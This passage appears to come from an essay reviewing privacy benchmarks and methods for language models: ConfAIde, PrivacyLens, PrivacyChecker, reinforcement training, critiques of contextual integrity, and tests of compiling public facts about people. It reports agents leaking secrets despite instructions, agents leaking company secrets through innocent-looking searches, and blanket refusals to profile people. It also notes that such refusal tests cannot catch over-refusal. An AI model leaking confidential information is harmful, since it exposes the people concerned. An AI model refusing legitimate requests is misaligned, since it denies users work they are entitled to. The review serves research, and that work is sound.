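*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark with four levels. In the first, a model rates how sensitive people would consider ten kinds of information, such as a social security number. The second has 98 short descriptions of who collects what information and why. The third has 270 stories in which one person confides in another, who then has a reason to tell someone else. The fourth has 20 meeting transcripts in which coworkers discuss an absent person's secret before that person joins, and the model has to write a summary for everyone. Li and colleagues took their meetings from this fourth level.

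GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.8 on the lowest level but only 0.1 on the third. In the meeting tasks, GPT-4 revealed the secret to the wrong people 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both had instructions to preserve privacy. So the models could recognise sensitive kinds of information but were poor at working out who should hear it.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models on actions instead of stories. The researchers collected 493 norms from American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and a survey of online workers, and turned each into a task for an AI agent with access to email, a calendar and similar tools. In one task, the agent sees in John's calendar that he is having lunch with a recruiter, then helps him write to his manager. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, again despite instructions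 to be careful.

These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which reviews later work, reports that larger models and deeper reasoning didn't solve the problem for agents that work with company documents.

### Teaching models the theory

Microsoft researchers have tested a privacy check that runs just before the model acts. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the PrivacyLens test and found that the model correctly identified the information as sensitive 98% of the time but still leaked it in 33% of cases. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy because it focused on finishing the task. The paper's method, PrivacyChecker, prompts the model to list every information flow with its five parameters, decide whether each flow is appropriate, and leave out whatever fails. Leaks fell from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36%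 to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

The researchers found that in 18 of the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1, the model had wrongly classified the flow as acceptable. In another 11, it had classified the flow correctly but included the information anyway. Leaks were also harder to prevent in more complicated work. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that, with PrivacyChecker, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 6.7% of live tests with two tools and 16.7% of those with three.

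Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained the models themselves. They had GPT-4 invent about 700 tasks, each with some information that the task required and some that the model should hold back. Each task followed one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. The models then practised and received a score for each answer:

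score = (share of the required items included) − (share of the restricted items included)

An answer with all the required items and one of two restricted items would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords, so no person had to read them.

On PrivacyLens, this training cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's leak rate from 50% to 34% and slightly raised its helpfulness. That is an impressive improvement from so few invented examples, but 34% is still high. The training didn't improve a Llama model that already leaked relatively little, at about 18%. A later method does better when a model accumulates information about someone. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the new method had leaked under 5% of the personal details by the end of 48 tasks, compared with about 21% for a model trained by Lan and colleagues' method and 26% for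 the untrained model.

Both approaches would need changes to handle the pharmacy list. PrivacyChecker checks one flow at a time, much as a platform moderator judges one fact at a time. Lan and colleagues' score counts items already labelled, so if the labels allow the woman's name, her branch and her dance class, an answer that joins all three gets a full score. Proportionality is the most promising of their three principles for call-outs because it limits an answer to what the task needs, and a complaint to a pharmacy needs little information.

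### Is this really contextual integrity?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers invoke contextual integrity but leave out much of its substance. They reviewed nine works on language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Most described information flows with all five parameters, but none carried out the final stage, in which an evaluator asks whether breaking a norm might be justified. Instead, the researchers treated laws or survey answers as the norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. They also warn that rewording a question can change a model's answer, which none of the nine works fully accounted for.

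Some benchmarks depart from the theory even further. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that the AgentDAM benchmark counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" and objects that attempts to apply it tend to fix the norms in advance.

Lan and colleagues accept that norms vary and change, but argue that a model that follows the theory even partly may be more trustworthy. That is fair for an agent booking a doctor's appointment, where hardly anyone disputes the norms. It is a weaker defence for call-outs, because the people involved disagree about the very question the missing stage is meant to decide. Even if a survey showed that most people would name the pharmacy assistant, the theory would still require someone to ask whether they should.

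### Does any benchmark test compiling?

ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and the newer benchmarks modelled on them test whether a model protects a secret it has already been given, such as one in a meeting or a calendar. They don't test whether it will compile public information about someone. In the pharmacy case, the model starts with no information and every fact is on an open page, so a model could get a perfect score on PrivacyLens and still write the viewer's list.

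Some tests come closer. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) describes a benchmark, TOP-Bench, in which agents combine harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. *MosaicLeaks* itself is about how an agent can give away a company's secrets through a series of innocent-looking web searches. Wen and Li test whether models can name an anonymous person, but a called-out person has often been named already.

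Chen and colleagues tested models on compiling public facts about named people. Without web access, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder declined to profile 29 of the 30 academics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 21. With web search and step-by-step reasoning, neither model declined any, yet Gemini's deep research mode declined all 30. Some of the refusals without web access may have been admissions of ignorance, but that can't explain the refusals in deep research mode, which is built for searching. Whether Gemini would profile someone depended heavily on which mode the user chose.

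Even so, that study measured how much a model would find and how often it refused, not whether it was right to refuse. It included no matching requests on behalf of a reporter or a worried former partner, so a model that refused everyone would have looked perfectly safe. None of these tests measures whether a model would handle the six pharmacy requests well, by answering the first two, taking care over the name, and identifying by the sixth what it has been helping to build.
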